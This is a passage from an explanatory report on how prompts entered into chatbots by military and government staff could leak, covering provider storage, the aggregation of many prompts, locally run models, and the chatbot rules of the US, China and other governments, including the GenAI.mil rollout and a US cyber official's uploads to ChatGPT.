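The ministry is right that providers commonly store prompts, and its claim that they train models on them is true of some services. Its word "easily" is accurate for stealing prompts from an unprotected database, but not for extracting one user's paragraph from a trained model.

Settings and contracts change these risks separately:

- Turning off training keeps the paragraph out of later models, but the provider still has the copy in the user's chat history.
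- Deleting a chat or using a temporary mode shortens storage, unless a court orders the provider to keep the data.
- A business contract can rule out training and limit how long the provider keeps prompts. Some contracts allow no storage after the model has answered.

Chinese users also have some choice. In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued safety requirements that obliged providers to let users refuse training on their input. A full national standard on the same subject, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. None of these protections binds a relay operator who keeps a separate copy.

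### Many harmless prompts

A paragraph that reveals nothing by itself may still be useful when combined with hundreds of others, which was the platoon leader's worry about the soldier's training plan. Combining them takes more work than reading one careless prompt, because someone has to obtain many prompts, work out which come from the same person or unit, and know enough to interpret them.

Providers can already do much of the sorting. Qian describes Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across accounts and conversations. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam with similarly structured prompts. OpenAI also grouped the accounts in its June report into clusters. Both companies were looking for abuse and already had the chats. A foreign agency would first have to steal them or compel the provider to hand them over.

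Relays make aggregation harder for the provider, which receives requests from the relay's address and may not be able to tell one user from another. The relay operator can aggregate more easily because it has each customer's prompts for every model in one place, probably with payment details attached.

Defense Opinion's *An Emerging Risk* applies the idea to American officers. In its hypothetical example, a student at a military college asks a chatbot how China would respond to an exercise to resupply the Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. One such question shows an interest in the subject, but the essay argues that a long series forms a "cognitive fingerprint" of how American officers think about escalation, logistics and allies.

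This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the essay gives no example of an adversary doing it. Its one real incident is from 2023, when Samsung engineers put source code and internal notes into ChatGPT. Those were already sensitive, so nobody needed to piece anything together.

Fitness trackers provide a better precedent. In 2017 the exercise app Strava published a world map of its users' routes. Analysts soon noticed that the routes, each harmless alone, together showed the outlines of military bases in places where hardly anyone else used the app. But Strava's data included exact locations, and the company itself collected and published it. Chatbot prompts are messier, so a spy would have to guess more.

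### Running the model locally

An organisation can close several of these routes by running an open-weight model on its own computers, as the PLA sought to do in its May 2026 tender. No outside company then receives the paragraph, so a foreign court can't demand it from one, and it can't end up in the training data for somebody else's model.

The organisation still has to protect stored chats, and it may do this less well than a large AI company. NSFOCUS, which sells security services, argues that the rush to install models such as DeepSeek privately has increased the risk of leaks. Xiao Wang's case fits that argument, since the attackers got in through his own unprotected computer. If an institute connects a chatbot to all its files without checking each user's permissions, employees may also get answers drawn from documents they aren't cleared to read.

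Memorisation becomes a risk again if the organisation trains the model further on secret documents. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered entire books from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model made by Meta. Someone who copied an institute's specially trained model could try to recover secret documents in the same way, with no provider watching for suspicious requests. The Chinese researchers who adapted ChatGLM2-6B avoided this danger by using public military news.

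Protected chatbots also carry the risk of aggregation. Defense Opinion argues that Gemini for Government, a protected service that the US Department of Defense gave its staff, keeps prompts off commercial platforms but gathers the military's thinking in one place, which creates a more valuable target. Cutting such a system off from the internet would force a foreign agency to find an insider or get physical access, as spies had to do before chatbots.

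## What rules have other militaries and governments set?

To keep their information out of chatbots, other governments have limited what staff may enter, banned particular products, or allowed only approved AI tools. The United States has done all three. Since December 2025 its military has also given every employee an approved chatbot and told them to use it.

### Limits on what staff may enter

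The broadest American rule covers every federal agency. It protects classified information and controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that isn't classified but that agencies must protect by law or policy, such as personnel records and police reports. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees how agencies handle both. In its Notice 2026-01 of 30 March 2026, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering either kind into an AI system if any of these things is true:

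- The system is "Internet-enabled".
- It connects to infrastructure outside the agency's control.
- It connects to anything else that lacks accreditation for classified information or falls short of the standards for CUI.

Read literally, the first condition rules out almost every chatbot, including those the US military has approved for CUI, because they can search the web. ISOO probably didn't intend this. It also wrote in the notice that "asymmetric" systems, which take in outside information but keep the user's input within a boundary set by the administrator, protect users' data better. It advised agencies to involve their technology, security and classification staff when deciding what a given system may handle. Employees therefore have to ask their agency whether a particular chatbot is allowed.

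The notice sets no penalties of its own. It relies on existing executive orders and regulations on both kinds of information and tells agencies to add AI to their policies.

The US military has had a similar rule since before ChatGPT existed. A Defense Department instruction from March 2020 lets personnel handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) only on the department's own systems or those of approved contractors. In *Large Language Models*, DeLaCerda explains this rule to his fellow Air Force lawyers and warns them not to rely on removing sensitive details first. It is often unclear which details are protected, and a vaguer prompt gets a less useful answer, which tempts the user to put the details back.

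Civilian departments have similar limits. The Department of the Interior (2026) lets staff use sensitive data only in tools that run inside boundaries it has approved. Each user is responsible for working out what is sensitive, either from a document's markings or by asking. Its examples of sensitive data include "pre-decisional information", such as advice on a choice the department hasn't yet made. In 2023, Britain warned its civil servants not to give public chatbots anything classified or sensitive, or anything that revealed what the government intended to do. Australia is more permissive with routine material, and lets public servants put information marked OFFICIAL, the label for everyday government business, into public AI tools, but nothing more sensitive.

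### The warning to bomb-disposal technicians

In early 2026 the US military's technical centre for bomb disposal told technicians not to upload restricted technical material to generative AI systems, including those the Pentagon has approved. DefenseScoop reported the warning in *Military warns EOD techs against uploading ‘highly sensitive’ bomb disposal data* (EOD stands for explosive ordnance disposal).

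The material is in a database of manuals for disarming American and foreign weapons. Some of it is classified and some is controlled unclassified information (CUI). Josh Phillips, a spokesperson for the naval centre that supports bomb-disposal teams, said that leaked material could reach adversaries or help someone build explosive weapons. Brian Castner, a former bomb-disposal officer, said that other countries would like to know which of their weapons the Americans can't take apart.

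The classified manuals are already barred from the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot, so the warning matters more for the controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the chatbot is accredited to hold. The database is open to all qualified bomb-disposal technicians, but the chatbot is open to more than three million people. DeLaCerda described the likely problem in 2025, before the current platform existed. Even on a system approved for CUI, users might see their colleagues' earlier prompts or get answers that draw on them. His example was military prosecutors and defence lawyers working on the same case, who should never see each other's prompts.

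It isn't clear that any technician had broken the rule. Internal correspondence seen by DefenseScoop suggested that users "may be attempting" to upload the material, while Phillips said there were no known incidents. Both can be true, since an attempt can fail or go unnoticed. Phillips also said the bomb-disposal community was looking for ways to use generative AI on its technical data, so it objects more to the available platforms than to the technology.

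### Bans on particular products

Most of the product bans target DeepSeek, which stores its user data in China. In January 2025 the US Navy told its members not to use it for work or personal purposes. At the end of that month Taiwan barred public bodies from using it, and in February its military set rules on AI for its personnel. On 4 February Australia ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek from their systems and devices. South Korea's defence ministry blocked access to it the same week.

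In July 2025, the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state administration, and its cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, issued a formal warning about them, citing weak data protection and the Chinese state's legal power over companies. Operators of critical systems, such as energy networks, had to take the warning into account in their risk assessments. NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open-weight models when an organisation runs them on its own premises and they have no contact with DeepSeek's servers. The Czech objection was therefore mainly to where the prompts go, much like the PLA's objection to public apps.

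A product ban is easy to enforce because an IT department can block an app or website without reading anyone's prompts. But a ban alone does little to protect secrets. An official who can't open DeepSeek can paste the same document into another public chatbot, so these bans only work alongside limits on what staff may enter.

In October 2023 the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, ordered defence staff and the armed forces to stop using apps that turn a person's photographs into AI portraits. One such app required at least ten pictures. Teodoro worried that someone could use the portraits to create fake profiles for identity theft and phishing, so his order protected soldiers' faces and identities more than their documents.

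The Pentagon's most disputed product ban arose from a disagreement over contract terms, not from concern about leaks. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered personnel to remove the company's products from national security systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Anthropic had insisted on terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge ruled that the designation was illegal.

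### From the Space Force's pause to GenAI.mil

The US military started by restricting chatbots. In a memo dated 29 September 2023, the Space Force told its personnel to stop putting government data into web-based generative AI tools and not to use such tools on government systems without specific approval. It attributed the pause to "data aggregation risks", according to the Reuters report *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*, published by KSL. Lisa Costa, its chief technology officer, wrote that the technology would "undoubtedly revolutionize" the service's work and promised new guidance within 30 days, according to a Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes (2023).

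The other services disagreed on how strict to be. The Navy had recommended against any operational use of commercial language models that same month, even when no CUI was involved. In 2024 the Army encouraged its commands to weigh the risks and benefits of generative AI tools instead of banning them, according to Executive Gov (2024).

The Air Force then built its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network. It launched the tool in June 2024 because leaders wanted to give troops a secure option before they put sensitive data into unauthorised ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports that more than 80,000 people tried it in three months and 700,000 had used it by the end. But the Army, which had its own chatbot, CamoGPT, blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data concerns, and kept it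 blocked for the rest of the year.

The Pentagon replaced NIPRGPT with GenAI.mil, a single platform for the whole department. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, announced it on 9 December 2025 in a release titled *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The platform began with a government version of Google's Gemini and is accredited for CUI at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

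ChatGPT and Grok took longer to arrive, and both went live on 31 August. The Pentagon had announced in February 2026 that it was adding ChatGPT. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), the military version, ChatGPT Mil, keeps users' data in its own environment, and OpenAI doesn't train on it. By late September, more than two million people had used the platform in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

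Each service decides how to apply the rules. The Navy Department made GenAI.mil its mandatory platform from 30 April 2026, and gave commands 15 days to report every generative AI tool they had or planned, according to Executive Gov. The inventory could reveal tools that headquarters didn't know about, but only if commands report them.

The Marine Corps, part of the same department, allows Marines, civilian staff and contractors to use the platform on government equipment. Its order, *ENTERPRISE GENERATIVE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AVAILABILITY AND GOVERNANCE*, permits controlled unclassified information but excludes personal data, health data and classified information. Later guidance for Marines, in Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, lists 36 categories of personal data as allowed, so pasting in a list of names could have broken the order but complied with the later guidance.

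*Generative AI at the DoW*, an article by the American law firm Tully Legal, warns service members that misusing generative AI could lead to charges under military law, discharge or the loss of a security clearance. The firm has an interest in worrying potential clients, but these are the usual penalties for mishandling protected information.

Canada's armed forces have also chosen a commercial product. The Department of National Defence's *Artificial Intelligence at your fingertips* (May 2025) tells staff that public AI tools are not secure and that the approved tool is Microsoft's Copilot, for unclassified data only. In a video, a fictional Captain Smith pastes a sensitive briefing note on troop deployments into a public chatbot to improve the note's grammar, and weeks later a journalist publishes strangely similar details.

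Captain Smith closely resembles the MSS's Xiao Li, who was also trying to save time on a report. The Canadian story is clearly a dramatisation, and it doesn't explain how the text got from the chatbot to the journalist, which is the hardest step. Unlike the Chinese stories, it includes an approved chatbot, which could have checked Smith's grammar if her note had been unclassified. Because the note contained sensitive information about deployments, she would still have had to check it herself.

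### The official with special permission

The best-documented American case involves Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) since May 2025. CISA defends the government's civilian networks and is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In June 2025, new DHS policy stopped the Coast Guard, also part of DHS, from using commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT for work and offered three federal tools instead, according to *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025).

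Gottumukkala had asked for special access to ChatGPT, which most DHS employees couldn't use. That summer he uploaded contracting documents to the public version. They weren't classified, but they were marked "For Official Use Only", a label meant to keep sensitive material from the public. The uploads set off several automated security alerts, and DHS began an internal review of whether they had exposed government information. Politico first reported the uploads on 27 January 2026, and TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* attributes the account to four DHS officials.

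CISA did not deny that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT. Its spokesperson, Marci McCarthy, said he had permission for use that was "short-term and limited". She said he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception granted to some employees, and that CISA still blocked ChatGPT by default. Nobody has published the dates of the uploads, as AI Incident Database's *Incident 1360* (2026) points out, so her account does not disprove the timeline given by the DHS officials, although International Business Times UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* treats it as doing so.

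McCarthy's answer also did not make clear whether the exception covered documents with that marking. Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about this on 5 February. He requested the terms of the permission, every uploaded document and the findings of the review, and asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files (Grassley, 2026). He set a deadline of 19 February.

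A week after the deadline, DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters, and Nick Andersen, CISA's top cybersecurity official, became acting director, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). It is unclear how much the uploads contributed to the move. Cybersecurity Dive called Gottumukkala "scandal-plagued" and described a morale crisis at the agency, which suggests he had other problems, while a DHS official praised his work.

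The agency's systems detected the uploads and raised alerts, but evidently didn't stop the files from reaching OpenAI. No report of the case suggests that an adversary obtained them. ISOO's notice came out about a month after his move. Its prohibition has no exception for senior officials, so a temporary permission like his could not now cover CUI.

### Do bans push staff towards unapproved tools?

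The common objection to bans is that staff will use chatbots anyway, on devices and accounts their employer can't see. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, raised a similar objection to the Space Force's pause, according to EEDesignIt's *Space Force Issues Temporary Ban on Generative AI Solutions*. He also had a financial interest, since his company's AI platform, Ask Sage, lost at least 500 Space Force users to the pause. He said some Defense Department users paid the $30 monthly fee themselves because Ask Sage helped them write reports.

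Staff who paid for Ask Sage out of their own pockets clearly wanted it. The Pentagon had temporarily cleared the tool for information fit for public release, so their purchases don't prove that staff were putting sensitive material into forbidden tools.

Pentagon leaders came to accept much of Chaillan's argument. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that the old rules had been unclear and that employees already used AI in their private lives, so "we just put it in front of them". In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), he said the number of AI users rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million six months later. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the 700,000 people who had used NIPRGPT, unless most of them had stopped using it.

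The growth is good evidence that staff will use an approved tool if they have one, although some of it may have come from Hegseth telling everyone to log in. The growth is much weaker evidence about leaks, because Michael didn't say how many of the new users had previously put work material into public chatbots, or how many still do.

An approved tool makes an ordinary mistake less serious, because the prompt stays in an environment the department has accredited. But it may also encourage people to upload more. Michael gave the example of an employee who uploads all the papers for an annual report to Congress and gets a draft in five hours instead of 200. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who works on cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* that nobody can wipe a system clean once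 the wrong information is in it.

Training might help, but it started slowly. When GenAI.mil launched, some staff complained to DefenseScoop that they had no clear guidance and that the tool had been "shoved into our face". By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one for every 30 users, and there was a waiting list. Michael was relaxed about this and compared the platform to a web browser, which staff can also misuse, but that comparison understates the risk because people rarely paste whole documents into a search box.

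Approved tools also have to compete with public ones. ChatGPT Mil launched with an older model than OpenAI's latest, although the newer one was due to follow soon. Gottumukkala, the head of a cybersecurity agency, sought out public ChatGPT the same summer his department was directing Coast Guard members to its own alternatives. If he preferred the public version, some of his staff probably did too.
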